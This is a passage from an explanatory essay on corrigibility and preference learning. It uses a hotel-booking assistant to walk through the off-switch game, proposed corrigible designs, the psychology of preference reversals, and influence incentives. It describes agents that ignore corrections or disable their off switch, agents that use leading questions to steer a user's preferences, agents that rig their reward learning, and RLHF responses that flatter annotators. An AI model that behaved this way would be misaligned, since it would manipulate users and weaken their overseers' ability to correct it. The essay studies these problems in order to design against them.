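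Carey chose these probabilities and losses to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common it would be. But the game shows that a robot can be uncertain in exactly the way its designers intended and still ignore a correction. A wrong prior could also make a robot ignore a correction. For the guarantee from *The Off-Switch Game* to hold, the AI would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter and its approximations free of bugs. Carey would rather shutdown depend on a weaker assumption, such as one small, verified part of the program working.

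A safeguard against some errors does not remove the others. Ten routine orders about hotels could easily fail to reveal a sign error that matters only in a rare emergency. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still cites Carey's objection as a limit on the off-switch result, and treats designing an agent that is stably indifferent to correction as an unsolved problem.

### Deference that does not depend on doubt

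An approval-directed Rob could keep asking even when he no longer had doubts, because Alice would want him to. Several other designs try to make an AI defer however sure it is. Each gives up something that the value of information provided.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) gives the AI five objectives, in order of importance: to wait for approval, keep its off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do its task well. Each objective has its own weight, and the gaps between the weights are large enough that no possible gain on the task can make up for failing to wait.

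Suppose the waiting objective has a weight of 1,000 and the task has a weight of 1. Waiting scores +1 on the waiting objective and booking at once scores −1, so waiting is 2,000 points ahead. If the hotel is worth at most 90, Rob waits even when he is certain that Alice will love it. Nayebi proves that such an agent always waits in a single-round off-switch game. The proof holds even if the agent is certain or the human is unreliable, and even if each side knows something the other doesn't, as in the file example.

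This Rob can no longer judge when a question is worth asking. If Alice's utility is certain to be between 0 and 100 and a question takes 1 point from her, Rob still asks, and she loses that point every time. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* imagines a household robot that asks permission before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a cushion. Such a robot would be so annoying that it would be practically useless.

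Waiting for approval doesn't guarantee a good result either. Nayebi proves that an agent can be corrigible and still do more harm than good. To rule this out, the human must refuse any plan that looks harmful given the information she has, and the user who gave a thumbs-up between two meetings didn't do that.

The guarantee is weaker for tasks with many steps. Nayebi's theorem limits the probability of a failure when the AI learns its objectives imperfectly, provided that the margins between the objectives exceed anything the AI could gain in later rounds. As the theorem defines them, the margins can be that large only if the AI values a reward in the next round at less than a ninth of the same reward now. An assistant that plans a trip over several days would have to value later rewards much more than that. Nayebi also says that the framework is not a ready-made solution for current language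 models.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) starts with any ordinary goal and changes how the AI scores its actions. The designers give the AI an option to reject corrections without penalty. The AI predicts how well each action would serve the original goal if it rejected corrections. That prediction becomes the action's score whether or not the AI actually rejects them, with a small bonus if it accepts them.

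Suppose Rob wants to complete a booking worth 10, Alice is about to stop him, and he would lose 1 point for disabling his off switch. The bonus is 0.1.

| Rob's action | Score under the original goal | Score after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Book, and ignore Alice if she says stop | 10 | 10 |
| Book, and obey Alice if she says stop | 0 | 10.1 |
| Disable the switch, and ignore her | 9 | 9 |
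| Disable the switch, and obey her | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the original goal, Rob ignores her. After the transformation, he leaves the switch alone and stops when she tells him to. He receives each score immediately and gives no weight to later ones, so he gains nothing by protecting his plans. Hudson proves that if the environment doesn't treat the two AIs differently, the transformed AI performs as well as the original until someone corrects it.

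Hudson tested this in two small grid worlds. In the first, an agent on its way to a target could disable two kinds of tile that might shut it down, one for legitimate shutdowns and one for illegitimate ones. Agents trained with the transformation usually disabled only the illegitimate kind. Agents with other training almost never did this, even when Hudson hard-coded them to accept legitimate shutdowns. In the second, an agent picked fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered a correction to its goal. The transformed agent stayed closest to the intended behaviour. A large reward for accepting corrections also worked fairly well, but it often led agents to ignore ripe fruit beside them and look for a correction instead.

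The transformation makes an AI accept corrections but gives it no new reason to ask for them. If the original goal is a cheap trip, Rob will book the room that can't be cancelled, unless Alice notices in time. She has to find the mistake herself, and by then the damage may be permanent. The designers must also define which corrections are legitimate and make sure that tampering with them always leaves the AI worse off. Hudson leaves tests on language models to future work.

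A more radical proposal makes corrigibility the AI's only goal. Under this design, Rob treats himself as a tool that may be faulty and tries to keep Alice able to find and fix his mistakes. He doesn't aim to get her what she wants, even when he knows what it is. He obeys her because her instructions are one of her ways of correcting him. He prefers steps she can undo and checks with her before taking one she can't.

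This Rob gives up good results that a bolder assistant would get. If he found a perfect room while Alice was on a plane, he would not book it unless she had already told him to. An equally cautious AI might find, during an automated test, that it could reach its target only by breaking into a machine that nobody had mentioned. Even if it thought there was an 80 per cent chance that the tester wanted this, it would report the problem and stop if it couldn't ask.

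The design also depends on obedience, honesty and caution all following from one simple aim that training could instil. Its supporters accept that training on examples might produce separate habits instead. Critics doubt that these qualities have a common core, and would rather start with an AI that shuts down on request and add the other qualities as gaps appear. Supporters reply that an AI that cared only about being easy to shut down might fake the other qualities during training to protect that aim.

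Even if the training worked, Rob could always do a little more to make himself correctable. He might spend a free hour looking for flaws in his own reasoning when Alice would rather he looked for a better hotel.

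## What if the user has no settled preference to report?

The arguments so far have allowed Alice to answer wrongly and Rob to misunderstand her, but they have assumed that she wanted something before he asked. In the Off-Switch Game, the action's utility to the human is fixed before the robot moves. In REVOIR, the user has an intent from the start of the conversation. Good's theorem adds up ratings over everything the user might want, and her answer only helps the AI work out which of these she does want.

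Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, write the assumption into the rules. Their version of the assistance game begins with a chance move that settles the human's utility function. She then sends the robot a message about her preferences, and the robot uses it to estimate the function. A human who makes mistakes still has an exact utility for every option. She picks option *z* over option *y* when

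ν(*z*) + *n*(*z*) > ν(*y*) + *n*(*y*),

where ν is her utility and *n* is a random error. Getting an answer wrong therefore means departing from a number that is already in her head.

Many of Alice's preferences are not settled. She knows without thinking that she needs a room for three nights. But she may never have considered how much a river view is worth to her, and she may decide only because Rob asks.

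### Asking the same thing in two ways

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic reviews two decades of experiments and argues that people construct their preferences while answering when the options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. He compares this view to a baseball umpire who says of pitches, "They ain't nothing till I call them." A second umpire calls pitches as he sees them, and a third calls them as they are. Similarly, people might report an existing preference with some error, as they do their body temperature, or simply know it, as they know the multiplication table.

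One way to test whether a user has a settled preference is to ask for it by two methods. If the preference already exists, both methods should rank the options in the same order, a principle called *procedure invariance*. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) reports a test of this principle on the balcony of a Las Vegas casino, with a professional dealer, a roulette wheel and players who staked their own money.

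Each player first chose one bet from each pair and played the ones they chose. In half of the pairs, both bets favoured the player. One offered a good chance of a modest win, and the other was a long shot at a large win. In a typical pair, the safer bet had 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 chance in 12 of losing 24. The long shot had 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 chances in 12 of losing 5. Each bet was worth 9 chips on average.

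Later, the players saw each bet on its own and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. The dealer spun the wheel to generate an offer, and bought the bet for that amount if the offer was at least as high as the player's price. A player's price affected whether the sale went ahead but not how much the dealer paid, so players had nothing to gain by exaggerating.

The table shows the results for the favourable pairs, from 53 games completed by 44 players.

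| Player's choice | Priced the safer bet higher | Priced the long shot higher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 44 | 185 | 229 |
| Long shot | 25 | 230 | 255 |

In 81 per cent of the cases where players chose the safer bet, they later put a higher price on the long shot. When they chose the long shot, they put a higher price on the safer bet only 10 per cent of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough to allow for the odds, whereas people choosing between two bets have no such starting point.

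A fondness for gambling does not explain the results for the other half of the pairs, though it might also have led players to ask high prices so that they could keep their bets. These pairs favoured the house, and one bet in each carried a risk of a large loss. In 76 per cent of the cases where players chose that bet, they later put a higher price on the other one. People who simply wanted to keep playing would not have priced the bet they had chosen below the one they had rejected.

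Random slips alone would also have to be very common to explain the results. Players priced the long shot higher in 86 per cent of the favourable pairs but chose it in only 53 per cent. If the prices showed their true preferences, they chose the wrong bet in 210 of the 484 pairs, or about 43 per cent, which is close to the 50 per cent expected from choosing at random. However, each player answered each question only once, so the experiment couldn't measure how much their answers would vary if they were asked again. More than three decades after economists took up the subject, *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* was still examining whether such variation could explain the effect.

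### Attempts to make the effect disappear

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit these findings as applied to economics. According to Slovic, they listed thirteen possible flaws, including that the experimenters were psychologists, and designed their own experiments to avoid them, but the reversals persisted. Another economist put the money on a desk in front of the participants and raised the possible losses, which made reversals somewhat less frequent but did not eliminate them.

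Two later teams did eliminate the reversals, in markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, received feedback and paid heavily for inconsistency. The results don't show whether people had settled preferences all along and needed practice to express them, or learned from the penalties to construct preferences more consistently. Alice books a few hotels a year and pays no penalty for inconsistency, so her answers to Rob probably resemble those of the first-time gamblers more than those of the trained traders.

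In 1990, Slovic, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman looked for the cause of these reversals by adding a fixed sum of money as a third option to each pair of bets. Suppose a participant preferred the safer bet but had put a higher price on the long shot. The researchers picked a sum between the two prices and asked the participant to choose between that sum and each bet. A participant who preferred the sum to the long shot had priced the long shot too high, judging by their own choices. Only 10 per cent of the reversals came from circular preferences. In the rest, prices and choices disagreed, mostly because people had priced the long shot too high. This doesn't show that the choices were the true preferences, since someone who took the prices as correct could equally conclude that the choices were wrong.

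The same problem arises without gambling. In one study, participants compared two road safety programmes, one of which would save more lives but at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67 per cent picked the one that would save more lives. Other participants saw the same figures with one missing, and filled in the number that would make the two programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4 per cent would have picked the programme that saved more lives. *Attentional shifts and preference reversals*, a later eye-tracking study of gambling decisions, describes the original effect as robust, although researchers still disagree about its cause.

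Rob could easily face this problem with hotels. He might ask Alice to choose between a reliable hotel and one that sometimes upgrades guests to a suite, or he might ask the most she would pay for each. If she behaved like the gamblers, she would choose the reliable hotel but name a higher price for the other. Rob's booking would then depend on how he had phrased his question, and neither answer would be a mistake. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) wrote of such reversals in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* that "one need not call this behavior irrational".

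### Three reasons for the same answer

These experiments show that preferences can depend on how someone asks, but they don't show why a person gave a particular answer. Suppose Alice says no to the expensive hotel. There are at least three possible explanations.

| What lies behind her "no" | Before Rob asks | If he asks again in different words |
|---|---|---|
| A settled preference, badly expressed | She would like the hotel, but she misreads his message | She will probably say yes |
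| An incomplete preference | She cares about comfort and about saving money, but can't rank the hotel against having no booking | She may say yes, say no or say that she can't decide |
| A preference formed by answering | She has no view about the hotel | Her reply depends on what the question makes her think about |

The reversed answers in Neth's calculations belong in the first row. For the second row, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe *preferential gaps*, pairs of options where a person neither prefers one to the other nor likes them equally. Their example is someone who must either stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They also cite experiments indicating that people have such gaps.

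A gap in Alice's preferences is different from indifference. If she liked two hotels exactly equally, a one-euro discount on either would lead her to choose it. If she can't compare them because one is quiet and the other is close to her friends, the discount wouldn't decide her choice. Rob could use a small discount to test for a gap, although a person who can't be bothered to think about one euro would respond the same way.

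Having a preferential gap is also different from failing to notice a small difference in utility. Benavoli and colleagues model someone who can't tell two options apart when their utilities are close. That person has only one utility function, and a more careful look could show her which option she prefers. Someone with a preferential gap can see the differences between the options clearly and still have no ranking of them.

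### How reliable does an answer have to be?

Neth's hotel figures can be extended to answers that are only partly connected with what is good for Alice, although he does not make this calculation. Suppose Rob again thinks her utility from the hotel lies between −40 and 60. Her answer reflects her interests with probability *s*, and is otherwise no better than a coin flip.

When her answer reflects her interests, deferring is worth 18, as before. When it is a coin flip, Rob books the hotel half the time. An average booking is worth 10, so deferring is worth 5 in these cases. Together,

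value of deferring = 18*s* + 5(1 − *s*) = 5 + 13*s*.

Booking outright is worth 10, so deferring is better only if *s* is more than 5/13, or about 38 per cent. This matches the earlier limit of 31 per cent wrong answers, because at that threshold the remaining 62 per cent of answers are coin flips, and half of those are wrong. Rob can do better by following Alice's answers than by booking outright even if most of them have nothing to do with her interests. If his range ran from −10 to 90, deferring would be worth 20 + 20.5*s* and booking outright 40, so *s* would have to be above about 98 per cent.

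The formula works for the first row of the table, where Alice has a preference but sometimes fails to report it. It does not work for the third. Suppose she has no view about the hotel until Rob writes to her. If he mentions the swimming pool, she says yes and afterwards values the stay at 30. If he mentions the bill, she says no and afterwards thinks the booking would have been worth −20 to her.

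No value of *s* describes this case, because she had no preference before the question for her answer to match. Her answer always matches the preference she has afterwards, which would make *s* 100 per cent. Entering that into the formula gives 18, but that figure depends on a 60 per cent chance that she already likes the hotel, and here the chance of a "yes" depends on what Rob mentions. Even Howard's clairvoyant could tell Rob only how she would respond to each message, not which response showed what she had wanted all along.

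The problem could be partly solved by having the range from −40 to 60 measure how good the stay would be for Alice, including how well she would sleep and whether she would regret the expense. There may be facts about some of this before she has an opinion, so *s* would again have a meaning. But Rob would then be serving her welfare instead of her preferences, and the two can differ. If he was confident that the hotel would do her good, he would have a reason to book it even after she had thought it over and refused.

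### Approval after reflection

Christiano's definition of approval offers another way to supply the missing fact. An approval-directed Rob needs to predict how Alice would rate the hotel booking if she understood it and had a few hours to decide. That prediction can be right or wrong even if she has never thought about the hotel.

The case is harder if her conclusion depends on how those hours go. Suppose she would rate the booking 30 if she started by remembering how tired she was after her last trip, and −20 if she started with her bank balance. If the two are equally likely, the expected rating is 5, so Rob books. If he instead gives her an afternoon to think and then does what she says, the expected rating is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 = 15. The extra 10 points are a real gain only if the conclusion she happens to reach should count for more than the one she would have reached by starting elsewhere.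 The definition assumes this without justification.

The preference a user reports can also depend on the form of the answer. Christiano asks for a score between 0 and 1. Slovic reports experiments in which people's attractiveness ratings for bets conflicted with the prices they put on them. A designer who asks for a score is therefore choosing one method over others that might produce different preferences, and a few hours of thought may not remove the difference.

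More time might make Alice's answer depend less on where she started, but Christiano chose a few hours because he worried that very long reflection could change a person's priorities. He might come to care less about the real world, for instance, or become convinced that he was living in a simulation. A few hours is a sensible compromise, but the exact length is arbitrary. Alice might give different answers about the hotel after two hours and after two days, though neither seems long enough to change her priorities that much.

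Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider informed preferences like these a partial solution. This approach works well when people are discovering what they already like, but less well when they change without becoming better informed, as when they practise an art form in order to come to appreciate it. Their new preferences are then no more correct than their old ones.

If Alice forms her view as she reflects, a question can give her material to reflect on as well as give Rob evidence. Slovic quotes a proposal that people who design surveys about the value of the environment should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". Rob would ask a better question if he included the full price, the cancellation terms and a cheaper alternative, and gave her until the evening to reply.

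This gives Rob more responsibility for how he asks. Slovic describes a similar argument by the philosopher Douglas MacLean about doctors who explain treatments to patients. If patients form their preferences during the consultation, a doctor can't simply present the facts and leave the choice to them, because the presentation helps shape that choice. MacLean thinks doctors should accept this role consciously and avoid dominating the patient, but he offers no simple rules for doing so. A reminder about the swimming pool is minor by comparison, but Rob might send thousands of such reminders.

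### Several utilities at once

An AI can also represent an incomplete preference directly, by modelling the user with more than one utility function. Suppose Alice judges the hotel by comfort, where it scores 30, and by thrift, where it scores −20. No booking scores 0 on both. The hotel is better on comfort and worse on thrift, and Alice has no view, even an unstated one, on how much each standard counts.

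If Rob insists on a yes or no, she has to weigh them somehow. With a weight *w* on comfort, the hotel's overall score is

30*w* − 20(1 − *w*) = 50*w* − 20,

so she says yes if *w* is more than 0.4. Benavoli and colleagues suggest that such weights vary from one decision to the next. If hers is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, she says yes two times out of three. A Rob who assumes that she has a single utility function will think that she gets it wrong the third time. If all her answers looked this unreliable, he would stop deferring to her, because a third is just over the 31 per cent limit. Yet she has made no mistake.

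Benavoli and colleagues prove a more general version of this. A rational human who has to choose between options she can't compare looks to the robot like someone who makes random errors, and the errors seem largest where her standards conflict. Deferring is then never the best option for a robot that is certain of her preferences. The researchers consider the way developers collect training data for language models defective, because annotators usually have to pick the better of two responses and can't answer that the two are incomparable.

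Benavoli and colleagues propose letting the user say that she has no settled preference, and having the robot learn several utilities. In a simulation, a program recovered the general shape of two hidden utility functions from 100 choices in which the chooser could keep more than one option. The robot rules out one of its own moves only if another *dominates* it, meaning that the other does better by the user's standards taken together. They prove that no other move dominates deferring to a rational human, whether or not the robot is uncertain.

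This is weaker than the original off-switch result. For the hotel above, booking scores 30 and −20. Deferring scores 0 and 0, because Benavoli and colleagues assume that a human who can't rank a proposal against what she already has will reject the proposal. Neither move dominates the other, so the theorem allows Rob to defer but doesn't require him to. The assumption also favours inaction. If Alice needs somewhere to sleep, leaving the hotel unbooked because she can't decide is a poor way to respect her indecision.

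Under this approach, Rob can still usefully ask Alice which options she is able to rank, as long as "I can't compare them" is among the permitted replies. If she gives that reply, he has no reason to keep rephrasing the question in search of a hidden ranking. He would do better to look for another hotel, perhaps one that scores 20 for comfort and 5 for thrift, which she would prefer to no booking by either standard.

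In this model, her utilities still exist before she sends her message, so the model covers incomplete preferences but not preferences she forms by answering. Adding more utility functions doesn't help if Rob's question creates one of them.

### What a good assistant would do

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that preferences are the wrong target for an AI that helps people across many parts of their lives. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, such as honesty, health or beauty. They propose modelling a decision in three steps. A person first evaluates the options by each value that applies, then weighs the values against one another as far as she can, and then decides. A preference is the result of the weighing, so she may have a different preference in another context, or none at all.

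They would therefore judge an AI by standards suited to its role. A general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, which society would have to agree on. In their account, such an assistant doesn't claim to be certain what the user wants. It recognises that some choices are hard, helps her make them with the best information available, and remains neutral about which option is better. It also respects the values behind her requests and the interests of other people.

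This gives Rob a reason to ask that doesn't depend on Alice already having a preference. A person choosing between two countries to live in may have no ranking for an assistant to discover, but it would still be wrong for the assistant to pick one and arrange the move. Asking leaves the decision with that person. Rob's question could be worth asking for this reason even if its value of information were zero or impossible to define.

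Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that current training already works somewhat like this. Annotators usually judge whether a language model's responses are helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would personally like to receive them. Their ratings teach the model a standard for assistants more than they teach it anyone's preferences. If so, developers could improve the training by stating that standard openly, including how an assistant should handle hard choices.

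The main difficulty is that the standard is vague and people will disagree about it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say definitively what it should contain. They want everyone with a stake to negotiate it, which could take a long time and might produce only generalities. A standard also wouldn't replace the earlier calculations. An assistant that respects Alice's autonomy still has to judge whether a question justifies interrupting her talk, which requires some estimate of what she wants.

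Choosing the hotel may be one of the easier cases. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list travel planning and buying groceries among the narrow settings where people are usually willing to trade off their values, such as time against comfort. A single utility function is then a reasonable approximation, and Rob can use the value of information much as before. But he needs to notice when a booking is part of a larger decision. If Alice hesitates over a room for a job interview abroad, she may be unsure about the hotel, or she may not have decided whether she wants to move.

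## Could asking change what the user wants, and could the AI gain from that?

If Alice forms her preference while she answers, Rob's wording can affect which preference she forms. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, so an assistant whose score depends on her satisfaction may gain by steering her towards an easy one. This is an *influence incentive*, a reason to change what the user wants or says rather than find out what she wants. Good's theorem doesn't cover this, because it assumes that what she wants stays fixed.

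### An honest question and a leading one

Suppose Rob thinks Alice is equally likely to want a quiet hotel or a lively one. The only quiet hotel with an available room is mediocre, so booking it is worth 1 if she wants a quiet one. The lively hotel is excellent, so booking it is worth 3 if she wants a lively one. Booking the wrong kind is worth 0.

If Rob books at once, he chooses the lively hotel, which is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If he asks a neutral question and she answers truthfully, he can expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. But he could also ask, "Wouldn't it be a shame to miss the rooftop bar?" Suppose this question always leads her to choose the lively hotel and she really does want it from then on.

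| What Rob does | Value by the preference she has afterwards | Value by the preference she had before |
|---|---|---|
| Books the lively hotel at once | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Asks a neutral question, then books | 2 | 2 |
| Asks the leading question, then books | 3 | 1.5 |

If Rob's score depends on how pleased she is afterwards, the leading question earns him one point more than the neutral one. If it depends on what she wanted before, the leading question is worth no more than booking without asking, because he learns nothing from her answer, and slightly less once we subtract the trouble of answering.

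Most leading questions sway only some people. Suppose the wording persuades two in five of the users who would have wanted a quiet hotel, so that 70 per cent ask for the lively one. The result is worth 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.4 by the users' later preferences and 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.8 by their earlier ones. Even a modest bias in the wording therefore makes the result better by their later preferences but worse by their earlier ones.

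The two reasons for asking also respond differently to what Rob already believes.

| Probability that Alice wants a lively hotel | Gain from a neutral question, compared with booking at once | Further gain from the leading question, by her later preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The value of information is zero when Rob is certain which hotel she wants. The influence incentive is greatest when he is certain she wants the one he can't easily provide. An assistant that thinks it knows its user well may therefore have a reason to ask leading questions even when it has no reason to ask honest ones.

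### Cake or death

The "cake or death" thought experiment, named after an Eddie Izzard comedy sketch, has the same payoffs but no leading question. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) imagines an agent that learns its values from people and assigns equal probability to two possibilities, that it ought to bake cakes and that it ought to kill people. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which is right before it acts.

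In the naive version, the agent judges its future actions by its present values, which are evenly split. If it asks and hears "cake", it will bake one cake, worth 0.5 by those values. If it hears "death", it will cause three deaths, worth 1.5. Asking is therefore worth the average, 1, while causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask.

A designer trying to remove an influence incentive could easily make the mistake of judging Rob by the probabilities he started with instead of by what Alice originally wanted. If she wanted a quiet hotel and said so, booking it is worth 1 by her original preference. It is worth only 0.5 by his original probabilities, under which she is still equally likely to want a lively one. If Rob used those probabilities throughout, he would value an honest question at 1 and would book without asking.

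The sophisticated version corrects this error. The agent has now worked out that the answer would be "cake", but its values stay evenly split between cake and death until somebody says so. Asking leads to one cake, worth 1, and not asking leads to three deaths, worth 1.5, so the agent prefers not to ask. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, it would want to hear "cake" and would give up some utility to make sure that it did.

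An ideal reasoner can't expect evidence to shift its beliefs in a particular direction, and Armstrong's remedy extends this rule to values. Whatever Rob does, the probabilities he might later assign to Alice wanting a quiet hotel should average out to the one he assigns now. A neutral question satisfies this rule because it is equally likely to move the probability from 0.5 to 0 or to 1. The leading question always moves it to 0, which breaks the rule.

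The rule isn't quite strong enough. Suppose Rob doesn't yet know which kind of hotel has the excellent room, but will find out before he books. He expects to score 1.5, because he will book the excellent hotel and has an even chance of it being the kind Alice wants. A friend of Alice's then offers to tell him something, and he knows it will be that she wants the kind with only a mediocre room. Hearing this would leave the probability of "quiet" at one half, as the rule requires, but would lower his expected score to 1, so he would rather not hear it. Armstrong therefore requires the rule to hold given any fact, such as that the lively hotel is the excellent one. Rob must then already believe what the friend would tell him, so he gains nothing by refusing to listen.

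Armstrong suggests that an agent that learns by asking could get the answer it wants by choosing whom to ask, waiting until they are tired, using ambiguous words, or presenting hypothetical cases that lead to a convenient generalisation. He also describes an agent that is indifferent to changes in its values. It follows its old values until the change and its new ones afterwards, and it gains nothing by encouraging or preventing the change. Such an agent wouldn't try to get a particular answer, but its indifference also gives it no reason to ask.

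### Learning that an AI can rig

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines these ideas formally for an agent that learns its reward function while acting on it. The learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent's actions can't change. The agent then learns about its goal as it would learn about anything else. The process is *unriggable* if no action changes the probability-weighted average of the reward functions the agent might end up with, and *riggable* otherwise.

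Their example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer. Succeeding as a banker brings a reward of 10 and succeeding as a doctor brings 1.

| What the child believes | The learning process | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on what | Uninfluenceable | Either parent would reveal the same fact |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable | Neither parent is the better bet for "banker", but if they disagree, the child's choice of parent decides the career |
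| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | The child picks a career by picking a parent |

Rob's neutral question is like the case where the parents agree, and his leading question is like the case where the child knows what each parent will say.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an agent can still benefit from influencing an unriggable one. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess and gives it the goal of winning with that colour. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals, so that its goal will be for its opponent to win. The chance that its goal will be a win for white is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent still makes the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

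A riggable process can make an agent do something that is worse by every standard it might adopt. If the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, whichever career follows, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point from becoming a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty in this way. They also prove that any riggable process would lead to such a sacrifice under some reassignment of the rewards.

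They then trained agents on a small grid with money, a stethoscope and two parents, each in a separate square. Every move reduced the agent's reward by 0.1. The standard agent adopted the goal named by the first parent it asked, and kept an even mixture of the two goals if it asked neither. A second agent pursued the goal the mother *would* name, which the researchers treated as correct.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent learned to do | Its true reward | Reward of the second agent |
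|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Ask nobody and take the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each, independently | Ask the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer from both, equally likely to be either | Ask the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother was certain to say "banker", the standard agent walked across the grid to ask a question whose answer it could already predict, because only hearing the answer would change its goal. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", it avoided them, because taking the money was worth 4.9 under its own mixed goal and asking would have lowered that value. The value of information can't explain either choice.

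The second agent illustrates a general method for making a learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues compare three ways of telling an agent to maximise a reward function written in an envelope. If the instruction refers to what somebody wrote an hour ago, the agent can't influence it. If it refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the message itself. If it refers to what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, the agent can still write a message, but this doesn't change the reward function it has to maximise. Rob's designers could similarly have him aim for what Alice would have said in reply to a plain question in standard wording. He could still mention the rooftop bar, but her reply wouldn't change his goal.

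This protection conflicts with users' desire to correct an assistant while it is running. Armstrong and colleagues note that a learning process which people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. If Alice can change Rob's goal halfway through a trip, he may gain by changing her mind. To prevent this, the designers would have to settle rigorously in advance what counts as asking and whose answer counts. That seems a serious drawback, because the assistant's main attraction is that its user can correct it.

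### A test that separates the two reasons

A *causal influence diagram* shows a decision problem as variables joined by arrows from causes to effects. Some variables are the AI's decisions and others make up its score. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) show how to tell from the arrows alone which incentives a design could create.

To look for an influence incentive, start at the decision and follow the arrows. If a route runs from the decision through some variable to the score, the AI may have a reason to control that variable. Everitt and colleagues call this an *instrumental control incentive*. If Rob's score depends on how well the hotel suits the preference Alice has afterwards, the diagram contains the route

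Rob's question → Alice's later preference → Rob's score.

If the score depends on what the user wanted before the AI asked, the AI can't raise its score by using the question to change what the user wants. The causal diagram has an arrow from the user's original preference to the score, but none from the question to that preference.

The value of information has a different test, which adds an arrow from a variable to the decision, as though the AI could observe the variable before choosing. The variable can be worth knowing only if it is still connected to the part of the score that the decision affects, after allowing for the decision itself and everything else the AI observes. Alice's original preference between quiet and lively hotels passes this test. Her favourite breakfast fails if no chain of arrows connects it with the score.

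No variable can pass both tests for the same decision. An AI can't observe the consequences of a choice before making it, so the test for the value of information covers only variables that the decision doesn't affect. An instrumental control incentive requires the decision to affect the variable. Rob can therefore have a reason to learn what Alice originally wanted and a reason to change what she will want later, but not the reverse. Her reply is an intermediate case, because his question affects it and it then guides the booking. He therefore has a reason to influence the reply even if her original preference determines his score. That reason can be harmless, since he gains by asking clearly enough to get a useful answer.

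Everitt and colleagues apply the method to a system that recommends posts and earns a point for each click. The posts affect the user's opinions, and her opinions affect what she clicks on, so the system may have an incentive to make her more emotional and easier to predict. They suggest rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of her original opinions. Changing her opinions then no longer earns it points, but showing her posts she would like still does. If developers train the model on people whose opinions earlier posts have already changed, that influence affects the reward again through the model's predictions.

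The method shows that an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is, and it works only if somebody draws the arrows correctly. It also doesn't cover side effects. Rob might have no reason to change Alice's taste and still change it by accident, for instance by always listing the lively hotel first.

### Why every choice of preference has a cost

Judging Rob by Alice's original preference removes the influence incentive in the hotel example, but Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* why this isn't a general solution. In their model, the way a person evaluates things can change at every step, and the AI's actions can affect that change. The designer has to decide which version of the person evaluates each step.

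One natural choice is to score each step by the user's preferences at that moment. Suppose an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He hates the idea at first, so the first exposure scores −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist who enjoys every later exposure, so each of those scores 100. The total is 0 after two steps and 100 after three, so an AI that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. Systems that recommend videos or posts and learn to maximise clicks over time work in much the same way, because each click reflects the user's preferences at the time.

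Judging everything by the person's final preferences is worse still, because it ignores his earlier objections. Even an AI that planned only one step ahead would then convert Bob. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to RLHF, since annotators judge a response after reading it. A response that flatters them or hides information can get a higher rating by changing their judgment.

Serving a user's initial preferences also causes problems. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns what he wants, it will keep feeding him theories and will draw him back if he loses interest. An AI that serves initial preferences can even change the person. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. The AI encourages him until he becomes a poet and finds that he hates it. It then keeps him writing poetry because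 he would have approved before he changed, even though each step is worth −10 by his new preferences.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such standards and find a flaw in each.

| Whose judgment counts | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards changing her into someone easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| The person at the start | Can stop her from developing, or make her later self miserable |
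| The person she would have become without the AI | Rules out helping her to do better than that, and can still reward bad influence |
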